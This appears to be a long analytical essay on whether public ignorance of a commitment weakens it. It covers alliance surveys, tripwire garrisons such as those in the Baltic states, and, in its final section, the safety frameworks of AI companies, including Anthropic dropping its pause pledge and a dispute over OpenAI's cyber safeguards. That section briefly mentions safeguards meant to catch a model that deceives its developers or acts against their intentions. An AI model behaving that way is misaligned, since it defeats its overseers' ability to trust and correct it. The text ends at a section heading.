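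*Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* did not find that telling people about a defence treaty increases their support for helping an ally. In March 2023, researchers gave 625 American partisans three facts about South Korea, drawn at random from a list of six, and then asked about four imagined conflicts. Reading about the 1953 defence treaty made no significant difference in three of the conflicts. In the fourth, in which China had seized a South Korean mining operation, it slightly reduced support, but that result could easily be chance.

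The researchers suggest that many respondents already knew that South Korea was an ally. That may partly explain the result, though fewer than half of Americans identified it as a treaty ally in Valentino's 2012 survey. About half the respondents saw each fact, so the comparison was between two groups of just over 300, and a study that small could easily miss a modest effect. The treaty was also only one of three bullet points, and the other two might have been South Korea's population and the size of its economy. Citizens would be more likely to notice a reminder repeated on every news programme for a week.

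A more recent American poll fits the earlier evidence that people will support defending an ally they know little about. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed 2,148 American adults in July 2025. *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* (Dong, Smeltz and El Baz) reports that in one half of the sample, 81 per cent favoured using troops to defend allies in general. The other half answered questions about particular countries. If Russia invaded, 62 per cent would use troops to defend Poland and 55 per cent to defend "a NATO ally like Latvia, Lithuania, or Estonia". Support was 52 per cent for defending South Korea against the North, and 41 per cent for defending Taiwan, with which the United States has no defence treaty.

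The question about the Baltic states told respondents that these countries were NATO allies. Very few Americans had identified Latvia as a treaty ally in Valentino's survey. Even if that share has since grown several times over, many of the 55 per cent probably could not have named the commitment, yet they supported it after a few words of explanation. The gap between 81 per cent for allies in general and 55 per cent for the Baltic states suggests that some people endorse the principle of defending allies more readily than its consequences. Smeltz warns in *Americans Support Using US Troops To Defend Poland* that media coverage and leaders' statements during a real attack could move opinion in either direction.

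None of this gives a value for d. The experiments measured support for fighting, not anger at a leader who refused to fight, and none of them seems to have compared people who had known of the alliance for years with people who had just learned of it. Long exposure also does not make everyone care. After years of news about the war in Ukraine, Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner (2026) surveyed 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy for *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*. About a quarter had pro-Western views and showed firm resolve, while another quarter had anti-Western views and were largely indifferent.

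### How leaders can explain a promise away

A leader who wants to abandon an obscure promise can try to be the first to explain what it meant. A Canadian prime minister could use Article 5's loose wording to present token aid as all that Canada had intended. People who had never heard of the article might accept this, especially if nobody in Parliament objected. In survey experiments, Americans' support for military intervention fell when the president and opposition leaders agreed that a treaty did not legally require the United States to send troops.

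Party loyalty gives a leader some of this influence even when politicians disagree. In another experiment in *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization*, respondents read an invented news report that quoted a promise to defend South Korea. On a scale from −5 to 5, Republicans' support for defending it was over a point higher when the promise came from Donald Trump than when it came from an unnamed expert. Democrats' support was 0.36 points higher when the promise came from Joe Biden and 0.32 points lower when it came from Trump. The report's apparent source (CNN, Fox News or the Associated Press) made no significant difference.

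The same researchers showed participants fictitious social media posts criticising South Korea. Republicans who read a mildly critical post were about a point less willing to deploy troops there than those who read none. Their support was about half a point lower still if the post accused South Korea of "ripping us off". Democrats' views changed little. Posts that appealed to duty and American values had no significant effect on either party, so reminding people of an obligation may affect support less than attacking the ally does.

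This influence has limits. In *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances*, Joshua Alley grouped each party's supporters by their views on isolationism and the use of force. His two experiments showed that party leaders could shift opinion on alliances widely, but not among the Democrats who most firmly supported alliances or the Republicans who most consistently doubted them. Some of a leader's own supporters would therefore resist his explanation, and the other party's supporters might reject it because it came from him. A prime minister is safest if he persuades the main opposition party to agree before he speaks.

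Knowing about a promise in advance might protect people against such explanations. A Canadian who has understood for years that her country's soldiers in Latvia would fight would have reason to doubt a prime minister who called them instructors. This is probably the strongest argument for informing the public early, but the experiments did not test it.

### Attacks that end quickly

A fast attack might succeed before the public has formed an opinion. States often take territory this way. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory, and only 13 in which a public threat made another state hand it over. In war games that RAND ran in 2014 and 2015, before NATO sent its battlegroups, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn within 60 hours, which is less than half of the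 week of headlines in the example.

Even after the fighting stops, a defender can keep its promise and voters can punish a leader who breaks it. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in August 1990, and the American-led coalition did not attack until the following January. Britain took ten weeks to recapture the Falklands. In both cases the public had plenty of time to learn what was at stake.

A fast attack weakens the commitment more by making the promise harder to keep than by outrunning the news. Recapturing Riga would probably cause more casualties and carry a greater risk of nuclear war than holding it. If the leader's net loss from fighting rises from 20 to 35, the share of the public who must know rises from one half to 35/40, or 87.5 per cent. The 80 per cent in the example would then be too few for the political penalty at home to outweigh that loss, even though they learned of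 the promise just as quickly as before.

### Politicians, officials and private promises

Some people at home already know of a commitment and don't need the press to tell them about it. On 31 March 1939 Britain promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence. Germany invaded on 1 September. When Neville Chamberlain told the Commons the next evening that a conference might still be possible, members of his own party were appalled. Several Cabinet ministers confronted him that night, and Britain sent its ultimatum the next morning. Although the guarantee was public, politicians forced him to act on it, and they took only a few hours. However, the promise had failed to deter Hitler, who seems to have expected Britain to find a way out.

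Dictators can also have an audience of this kind. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that many depend on party officials or military officers who can remove them. These elites make a threat more credible if they can act together, if they dislike backing down, and if foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk. Weeks found that democracies had no significant advantage over most dictatorships in making their threats believed. The exceptions included regimes in which one man controls the party, the army and the secret police, so that nobody can safely organise against him. *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* measures a country's capacity for audience costs by whether there are alternative rulers and how hard it is to mobilise against the current one. Dictatorships differ in this capacity from one another as well as from democracies.

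Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that elites dominate decisions about war in democracies too. Presidents worry about legislators, military commanders and senior officials, who can obstruct the rest of a president's programme. Voters often notice a problem only when these insiders complain in public. Suppose that, in the numerical example, the insiders could impose a penalty of 10 by themselves. The public would then have to add just over 10, which requires just over 25 per cent of people to know of the promise. The 30 per cent who knew beforehand would be enough, even if no one else ever heard of it.

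Saunders's argument also shows how the public might never find out. A president can keep potential critics quiet by offering them concessions on other issues or a say in how the war is run. The public is then less likely to learn of the breach, so q falls. Elites can therefore make a commitment more credible by punishing a leader themselves, or less credible by helping him hide the breach.

A promise can bind a leader even if only a foreign government knows of it. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo explained that a leader who offers secret assurances to an adversary gives that adversary information it could reveal. If disclosure would hurt him at home, the offer is evidence that he is serious. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador brought Robert Kennedy a letter setting out the secret bargain over the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy gave it back, saying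 that its publication could harm his political career.

Private promises to an ally are riskier. In letters written in November 1972 and January 1973, President Nixon assured South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would retaliate forcefully if North Vietnam broke the coming peace agreement. Congress did not know of the letters. Nixon resigned in 1974, and the United States did not intervene when North Vietnam launched its final offensive the following year. A former South Vietnamese minister published the letters on 30 April 1975, the day Saigon fell, so the public learned of the promise too late to make anyone keep it.

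### When an adversary mistakes ignorance for indifference

Deterrence can fail even if the public would punish a breach severely. If an adversary judged the leader in the example by a poll taken before the headlines, it would expect him to back down. It would attack, the headlines would follow, and it would face a war it had not expected. To avoid this mistake, the adversary has to predict what the public will know once the headlines appear.

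There is little evidence that adversaries make this mistake. The nearest case is probably Argentina in 1982, since the junta underestimated Britain's response over islands that few Britons thought about. But according to Slantchev, the generals thought a military clash unlikely because Britain was far away and they believed it would not fight without American support, which they did not expect it to get. He does not mention what British voters knew about the islands.

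Better-known claims of this kind concern people's unwillingness to fight rather than their ignorance of a commitment. In February 1933, students at the Oxford Union voted by 275 to 153 that they would in no circumstances fight for king and country. Winston Churchill later claimed that the vote had encouraged Britain's enemies to think Britain decadent, but historians have found little sign that it influenced Hitler. Moscow would have even less reason to rely on a poll about whether Canadians know of their battlegroup in Latvia. A Canadian who does not know about the battlegroup has not said that she would refuse to defend Latvia, and she might well support defending it if she learned that Canada had promised to.

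## Whether stationed troops commit their country to fight

A tripwire force is usually thought to deter attack because its soldiers' deaths would make voters demand war. If public ignorance can weaken any deterrent, it should weaken this one. Many analysts saw NATO's Baltic battlegroups as tripwires when they arrived in 2017, so the theory applies directly to the Canadian troops in Latvia.

### Why dead soldiers might start a war

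Schelling's example was West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. About 12,000 allied soldiers were stationed there, including about 7,000 Americans, far too few to hold off the Soviet army. In *Arms and Influence* he asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would be so dramatic that the United States would have to respond, and that Soviet leaders knew it. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) quote Glenn Snyder's similar remark from 1961 that a tripwire ties the nuclear powers to Europe's defence through "something stronger than a treaty contract".

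Schelling did not distinguish between pride, honour and reputation, as Reiter and Poast point out. His argument is easier to test if we separate revenge, reputation and political pressure on the leader, because each depends on the public in a different way.

The desire for revenge is an emotional response to soldiers' deaths. People can feel it as soon as they learn from the news that soldiers have died and who killed them, even if they had not known the soldiers were there. However, surprise may direct some of their anger at their own government. When Islamic State fighters killed four American soldiers in Niger in October 2017, even some senators said they had not known how many troops the United States had in the country. Much of the debate that followed was about what the soldiers had been doing there, and the United States did not send a large force to avenge them.

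A country's reputation depends on what other governments would conclude if it let an attacker kill its soldiers and keep the territory they were guarding. Those governments already know about the garrison, so a leader who worried about their opinion might fight even if no voter had heard of the garrison.

Political pressure is the audience cost described in earlier sections, so it depends on what voters and the leader's own party know when they judge him. News of a broken treaty might not reach all of them in time, but they would almost certainly hear about dead soldiers, because the soldiers' families, local newspapers and opposition politicians would all talk about them.

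None of these motives requires the public to know about the troops in advance, since people would learn of them from the attack. A leader would also have to decide what to do about the surviving soldiers. If Russian forces surrounded a Canadian base outside Riga, the prime minister could not avoid the war by staying silent. He would have to reinforce the soldiers, try to get them out or let them surrender, whether or not Canadians had known about them beforehand.

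### How much support the troops add

Survey experiments suggest that the public reaction would be weaker than Schelling supposed. In a study published in June 2018, Ward and Musgrave recruited 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 characteristics of each scenario, such as the number of American troops in the victim country and the casualties the United States could expect. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each characteristic separately.

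| Characteristic of the scenario | Compared with | Approximate change in support for intervention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No US troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No US troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
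| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties | Several hundred | −17 |

A small garrison raised support as much as a large one, as tripwire theory would predict. But the increase was slight, and pessimism about the war could easily outweigh it. If the effects simply add up, a country with an American garrison and a treaty but poor prospects would get about 7 points less support (3 + 5 − 15) than a country with neither that the United States was almost certain to save.

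The experiment can also be used to estimate the effect of greater public awareness. The researchers told every participant whether there were troops in the victim country. If the garrison raises support by 3 points, but only among people who know about it, increasing awareness from 30 to 100 per cent would raise support across the whole population by about 2 points (0.7 × 3). Mechanical Turk users are not a representative sample, but the true effect would have to be several times larger for a publicity campaign to make much difference.

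The troops in these scenarios were close to the fighting but had not been attacked. Ward and Musgrave expected that deaths might produce a stronger reaction, and their preprint *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) examined direct attacks. Hypothetical attacks on American troops overseas increased support for escalation only modestly. The answers suggested a desire for revenge more than a concern for reputation, and a public could feel that desire within hours of first hearing about the troops.

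The published version, *The tripwire effect*, combines a conjoint experiment with vignette experiments, in which each group reads a different version of the same story. It concludes that the effect on Americans is at best "far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

In two other experiments, both cited by Reiter and Poast, respondents judged the leader instead of the war. In Tomz's research on empty threats, respondents disapproved of the president more when they read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns told British respondents about a prime minister who threatened terrorists holding British soldiers and then failed to act, and found more disapproval when four British pilots had died. Disapproval is closer to what a leader fears than lack of support for intervention, but in both scenarios the leader had also failed to carry out a public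 threat.

Even a small increase in anger can matter when a leader is close to fighting. In the earlier example, a fast conquest raised the leader's net loss from fighting to 35. The penalty for backing down was 32 once 80 per cent of the public knew of the promise, so he backed down. If the deaths of soldiers made voters 10 per cent angrier, the penalty would rise to 35.2 and he would narrowly prefer to fight. But if the same deaths made everyone expect a bloodier war, his net loss from fighting might rise to 40, and he would still back down.

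A leader who wants to stay out can also try to calm the public. Rachel Stein, whose study of revenge Reiter and Poast draw on, found that even a vengeful public does not demand war at the slightest provocation. Leaders can turn its anger into support for war with the right rhetoric. A prime minister who called the deaths in Latvia a tragedy and urged a ceasefire might get a very different reaction from one who called them murder.

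### Why a larger garrison deters more

Reiter and Poast argue that troops deter by being able to fight. An attacker who expects the troops' home country to enter the war may still attack if he thinks he can win before help arrives. He could then fortify what he has taken, and that country might decide that recapturing it would take too many lives. On this view, a force must be large enough to defeat the attack, or at least slow it until reinforcements come.

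Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, partly because he thought the Americans would interfere. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops remained, and American officials privately called the remaining force a tripwire. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim persuaded him it would succeed within days.

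Besides the change in the garrison's size, two events that year may have made Stalin bolder. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the war, but the Soviet records they cite show that Stalin asked about the troops repeatedly and cared a great deal about speed.

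The United States fought for South Korea even though it had almost no troops left there, which complicates the case against American credibility. President Truman committed ground troops within a week of North Korea's invasion, and his reasons had little to do with the few hundred American advisers in the country. He thought letting South Korea fall would encourage communist aggression elsewhere. Stalin's plan failed because he overestimated how quickly the North could win.

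In 1914 German generals attacked Belgium even though they expected Britain to fight. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, assumed that British troops would arrive too late to save Belgium or France. The Belgian chief of staff had estimated that the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders, and it had 25,000 when the Germans arrived. In the decision rule's terms, Moltke already put the chance of a fight close to 1 but thought the loss would be small. A few British soldiers whose deaths guaranteed Britain's entry would not have changed his expectations. Reiter and Poast think that a larger British force, able to delay the advance, would have deterred him.

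No British garrison was stationed in Belgium, and Belgium's neutrality made one very hard to arrange in peacetime. A small garrison might have influenced the German chancellor, who had more hope of British neutrality than the generals did. But if Reiter and Poast are right about the generals, no amount of public support in Britain would have stopped them.

Reiter and Poast doubt that even Berlin was a success for tripwires. According to the archival research they cite, Stalin did not intend to invade West Berlin in 1948, and neither did Khrushchev in the 1950s or early 1960s. The Soviet and East German discussions they describe from Khrushchev's time were about refugees, recognition of East Germany and how the West would react if the border closed. They conclude that there was no attack for the garrison to deter in those crises. They may be right, but leaders may not discuss an attack they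 have already dismissed as suicidal. The records cannot show what Soviet leaders would have considered if the city had had no Western troops.

### Leaders who would rather not have a tripwire

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter argues that governments do not trust tripwire forces to deter attacks and do not want those forces to oblige them to fight. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe with the aim that their deaths would commit the United States to fight. He also argues that governments which fear being dragged into a war move their troops out of the way.

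In February 2022, as Russia massed its forces around Ukraine, the United States and Canada moved their military trainers out of the country. They had never promised to defend Ukraine, and they did not want a Russian missile strike on their trainers to draw them into the war. That same month, Canada announced reinforcements for NATO's mission in Latvia, where it had a treaty commitment. Troops can therefore be good evidence of a government's intentions, as long as it is willing to leave them in place once an attack looks likely.

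Scholars dispute how often small states draw powerful allies into wars those allies would rather avoid. *Dangerous allies* (2025) notes that some of the most authoritative research finds this exceedingly rare. Governments might still fear being drawn in, or this might be rare because they take the precautions Reiter describes.

### The case for small garrisons

Slack's doctoral dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), offers the most developed defence of tripwires. It argues that scholars have underestimated them because they cost little at the outset. In its account, a small force in a threatened country makes it hard for the defender to stay out of a war because of nationalism, which Slack regards as universal. People identify with soldiers as fellow members of their nation, which suggests why they might react strongly when soldiers die in a place they could not have found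 on a map.

Chad, one of the cases Slack studies, shows what a modest force can achieve. France sent about 3,000 troops there in August 1983 to stop Libyan forces and Chadian rebels from advancing south, and drew a line across the country along the 15th parallel. When rebels raided south of the line the following January and shot down a French aircraft, killing its pilot, France moved the line about 100 kilometres north. Libya did not launch a major attack across it while the French were there. But the French had combat aircraft and could have inflicted serious damage, so the case fits Reiter and Poast's theory nearly as well as it fits Slack's.

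Cyprus, which Slack also covers, is harder for tripwire theory to explain. Greece had about 950 soldiers there under a 1960 treaty. Turkey invaded in July 1974, after the military regime in Athens had backed a coup on the island, and dozens of the Greek soldiers died in the fighting that summer. The Greek public was well aware of Cyprus, and most of the islanders were ethnically Greek, but Greece still did not go to war with Turkey. Its mobilisation was chaotic and the regime fell within days. The civilian government that replaced it did not think Greece could win, because Cyprus was too far away to defend. It pulled Greece out of NATO's military command in protest.

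Statistical evidence on stationed troops in general is more favourable. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) uses data since the Second World War and finds that deterrence failed less often for American allies when a larger share of American military capability was on the ally's own territory, and more often when a larger share was only nearby. The paper suggests that nearby forces leave the adversary unsure of American intentions, because the United States can choose whether to use them. This supports the idea that putting soldiers at risk shows commitment. However, troops already in the country can also fight sooner than troops at sea, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the effect comes from commitment and how much from military strength.

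### What happened when soldiers died

The United States has often lost soldiers abroad without widening the war. Reiter and Poast cite the deaths in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, after which American forces eventually withdrew without a public backlash. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, there was no public outrage, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. Congress loosened the neutrality laws the following month, but the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

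Those soldiers and sailors were not guarding an ally from invasion, so their deaths are only a rough guide to Latvia. Americans also reacted differently when they thought more was at stake. According to RAND's *Americans Will Back Military Action Overseas* (2005), public support for the Iraq mission strengthened after insurgents shot down a helicopter near Fallujah in November 2003, killing 16 soldiers. Eric Larson, its lead author, found that the key belief predicting support was how important people thought the stakes were. On that evidence, Canadians' reaction to deaths in Latvia would depend largely on whether they thought a Russian conquest there threatened Canada or NATO.

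The attack on Tower 22 comes closer to testing whether the public needs to know about the troops beforehand. Tower 22 was a small American outpost in Jordan, near the Syrian and Iraqi borders, that supported American troops in Syria. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit it while most of its 350 soldiers were asleep, killing three Army reservists and injuring dozens of others. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that Army investigators found the attack was probably preventable and blamed complacency, indecision and negligence at the base.

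Few Americans are likely to have known about the outpost. In YouGov's poll on Syria, completed less than two weeks before the attack, most respondents did not know about the troops there, who had received much more publicity. Even Jordan's government at first said the attack had taken place outside its territory. The deaths were nevertheless front-page news within hours, and several Republican senators called for strikes on Iran itself.

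President Biden promised to respond, and on 2 February American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Five days later an American drone killed a militia commander in Baghdad. Earlier militia attacks had killed no American soldiers and had drawn smaller strikes, so the deaths clearly affected the response. But Biden said he did not want a wider war, and he did not bomb Iran or send an army after the militias. Two days after the deaths, before the main American strikes, Kataib Hezbollah announced that it was suspending its attacks. American officials thought it was the militia most likely to be involved, and it evidently did not expect Americans' ignorance of Tower 22 to protect it.

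The American retaliation counts against the awareness argument, because most Americans had never heard of the soldiers whose deaths prompted it. But it does not prove that tripwires work. The militias had kept attacking American bases for months despite the risk of killing someone, and a few days of air strikes are a much smaller undertaking than a war with Russia. The attack also did not threaten Jordan with conquest, so Biden could satisfy the desire for revenge without having to decide whether to defend an ally.

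### What reassures the allies

Allies judge stationed troops by a different standard than adversaries do. If Healey was right that reassuring Europeans takes far more credibility than deterring Moscow, a force that might make Russian planners hesitate could still leave Latvians worried. "Trivial Tripwires?", by Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, compares four ways of reassuring an ally: tripwires, forces able to fight, temporary demonstrations such as exercises, and forces kept offshore. It relies largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. According to Mastro's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, the study found that forces able to fight, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment, made countries feel safest.

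Former senior officials from the Baltic states gave similar answers in interviews reported in *Rethinking Reassurance*, by Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg. They valued deployments that put Americans at risk, but also wanted advanced weapons to counter Russian airpower. A former Estonian defence official said that such weapons make tripwire forces more effective. The paper goes further and recommends armed drones and ships with air defences, partly because a president who dislikes casualties would be less likely to withdraw them in a crisis. Schelling valued the Berlin garrison because its soldiers were exposed, but Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg worry that an exposed force might be withdrawn.

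Mastro objects that what reassures Europeans may not reassure Asian allies. She also argues that a force is a tripwire because of the danger it faces, whatever its size. A thousand soldiers beside the border would die in the first hours of an invasion, but in a distant port they might be able to leave. A poll that asked people only how many troops were abroad would therefore miss much of what adversaries and allies look at.

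People in the host country are much more likely to notice the troops than people in the country that sent them. In December 2023, before most of the German brigade had arrived in Lithuania, a poll for the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence found that 85 per cent thought the brigade would improve their security. In addition, 84 per cent said that allied forces deter hostile action, and 79 per cent believed that NATO membership had prevented Russian military aggression against Lithuania. The ministry had an interest in these results, but German soldiers are a familiar sight in Lithuania and their arrival has been a major political subject there for years.

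A host government that is aware of the commitment can affect what the public in the sending country learns. If Canada hesitated to defend Latvia, Latvian ministers would probably appear on Canadian television that day to remind viewers of the promise and the soldiers. They would be informing the public, a job that Potter and Baum assign to the opposition. This would be especially useful if Canada's main parties had agreed to keep quiet.

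*Outside the Wire* (2020) surveyed people in 14 countries that host American forces and found that those who had contact with the troops, or benefited from them economically, were more supportive of the troops' presence. This is a correlation, and people who already like Americans may be more willing to work on a base or befriend soldiers.

Reassuring an ally can have unwelcome effects. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2018) found in *Tripwires & Free riders* that people in countries with more American troops are less willing to fight for themselves. If the troops' presence causes this reluctance, a garrison that reassures an ally could also weaken its resistance, and an attacker would take that into account. But Germany and Japan have hosted large American forces since their defeat in 1945, and that defeat may explain much of their citizens' reluctance.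 The same article mentions Lauren Sukin's finding that credible American commitments increased South Koreans' support for acquiring their own nuclear weapons. Some of them may fear that a protector willing to use nuclear weapons could drag them into a nuclear war.

### From battlegroups to brigades in the Baltic states

NATO has been replacing its small Baltic garrisons, whose deaths in an attack were meant to draw their countries into the war, with forces that could also help defend the territory. The battlegroups it agreed to send in 2016 had about 1,200 troops each. In Latvia, Canada's battlegroup became the core of a multinational brigade in 2024, and Canada planned to have up to 2,200 of its own troops there by 2026. In August 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney extended the mission to 2029. In Lithuania the battlegroup had about 1,600 troops in early 2024. Germany formally established its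 much larger brigade there in May 2025 and aims to have it fully ready by the end of 2027. Britain's contingent in Estonia is still closer to the earlier small garrisons, even with the 1,200 troops expected there next year.

These forces may still be too small to hold the region without help. The RAND researchers who ran the Baltic war games estimated that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, could prevent a rapid defeat if they had enough air and artillery support. The Canadian and German brigades supply part of that force, and the Baltic states have expanded their own armies since 2016. Russia has also lost many soldiers and vehicles in Ukraine, although it could rebuild its army after the war. A Russian planner would now have to expect a longer fight than the one in the war games. By Reiter and Poast's reasoning, this strengthens deterrence whether or not Canadians have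 heard of the brigade.

It is less clear what the United States would do. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch institute, describes an administration that wants to shift responsibility for European security to Europeans but struggles to balance its conflicting aims. ICDS (2026), an Estonian institute, wrote in May that the war with Iran had caused perhaps the most severe crisis in NATO's history, although the United States had not formally renounced Article 5.

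The effect of a tripwire in the Baltic states depends on whose troops are stationed there. The Cold War garrison Snyder described was meant to bring a nuclear-armed country into the war. An attack on British troops in Estonia would still do that, but Canada and Germany have no nuclear weapons. Killing Canadians in Latvia might well bring Canada into the war, but Moscow would have to judge separately whether Washington, London or Paris would risk a nuclear exchange to defend Riga.

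## Whether AI companies' safety pledges bind if few people know them

AI companies make public commitments too, and most people have probably never read one. A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher Critical level needs them during development. If the awareness argument applied to frameworks, these rules would restrain companies very little.

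### How a pledge differs from a threat

Unlike a deterrent threat, a safety pledge restrains the company that makes it. Its audience includes people whom a dangerous model could harm, governments deciding whether to regulate, and rival developers deciding how careful to be. In this respect, making a pledge is like reassuring an ally, which takes more credibility than deterring an adversary. A one in four chance that a company would keep its pledge would not reassure anyone who thought its next model could help terrorists make a virus.

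A company can also gain by breaking its pledge, because it can train or sell a model sooner. Let B be that gain, P the penalty if people who can punish the company find out, and s the chance that they do. Leaving conscience aside, the company keeps its pledge only if

sP > B.

If B = 20 and P = 40, s must exceed one half, as in the Latvian example. In that example, news of an invasion would inform the public, but a broken safety pledge may produce no news, because the company just has to keep its computers running after a test whose result outsiders have not seen. If s is only 0.1, even a penalty of 190 is too small, because 0.1 × 190 = 19, which is less than B.

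Public ignorance is therefore a bigger problem for safety pledges than for garrisons, at least when nothing visible goes wrong. But a few well-informed people may be enough to raise s if they can punish the company themselves or alert others who can.

### Who could detect and punish a breach

| Audience | What it can do | What it would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Object, resign, or alert regulators or the press | The rule and the internal test results |
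| Customers | Buy from someone else | That the company broke its pledge, and how this affects them |
| Investors | Withhold money or put pressure on the board | Whether the breach could lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales |
| Rivals | Publicise the breach or relax their own safeguards | Roughly what the model can do and how well the company protects it |
| Regulators | Investigate and fine | The text of the pledge and the company's records |
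| Courts | Order the company to stop or pay damages | That the company broke a legal duty, which a voluntary pledge may not create |
| Voters | Press politicians for stricter rules | That the company broke a promise, or just that something went badly wrong |

Staff are best placed to notice a broken pledge. Under OpenAI's framework, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, with limits for highly sensitive information. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to show most staff unredacted risk reports, accept anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and protect those who complain. Employees have some of the power that Saunders attributes to political insiders, since outsiders often learn of a problem only when insiders speak up. But employees who own shares would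 lose money if a pause let a rival overtake the company.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The policy's changelog describes the 2024 revision as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

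Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

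Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can make such an argument and it needs time to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a company would be most tempted to go ahead. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in.

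The new policy was not weaker in every respect. GovAI, a research institute, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review any report that covers a model capable of greatly accelerating AI research and whose public version leaves out important information. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

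News of the change spread well beyond specialists. PC Gamer, a video game publication, covered it. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge, and quoted an executive who had told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Some readers must have first learned of the pledge from reports that Anthropic had dropped it.

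The clearest effect was a loss of trust in Anthropic among people who already followed the company closely. thezvi reports in a newsletter post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, so Anthropic's rivals may have lost some trust too. It is much harder to find evidence that customers, investors or regulators punished the company.

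The reaction was probably milder partly because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. Nobody could point to a victim of that decision, whereas a prime minister who abandoned Latvia would do so while Russian troops were advancing. Anthropic might have faced a stronger reaction if it had left the promise in place but kept training a model that its own tests showed to be too dangerous.

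The old promise may still have had an effect while it lasted, despite the light penalty for dropping it. Anthropic says one of the policy's successes was that it forced teams to finish difficult safety work on time. A pledge can do this if managers and engineers take it seriously, even if nobody outside the company has heard of it. But outsiders could not hold the company to the pledge once its leaders decided that it no longer made sense.

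### OpenAI's dispute over the High level

In February 2026 OpenAI faced a public dispute over whether it had followed its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. When the company uses such a model widely in its own work, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or acts against their intentions.

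A watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said in response that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not shown this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and that the framework was ambiguous.

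Both sides could find support in the text. The framework mentions long periods of independent work when it explains the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it does not repeat that condition. Very few voters would have noticed the discrepancy. The Midas Project noticed because it regularly compares what companies do with what they have promised. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that such commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on the issue, so its judgement needs checking, which readers can do against the published framework.

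### What OpenAI promised at the Critical level, and what it did

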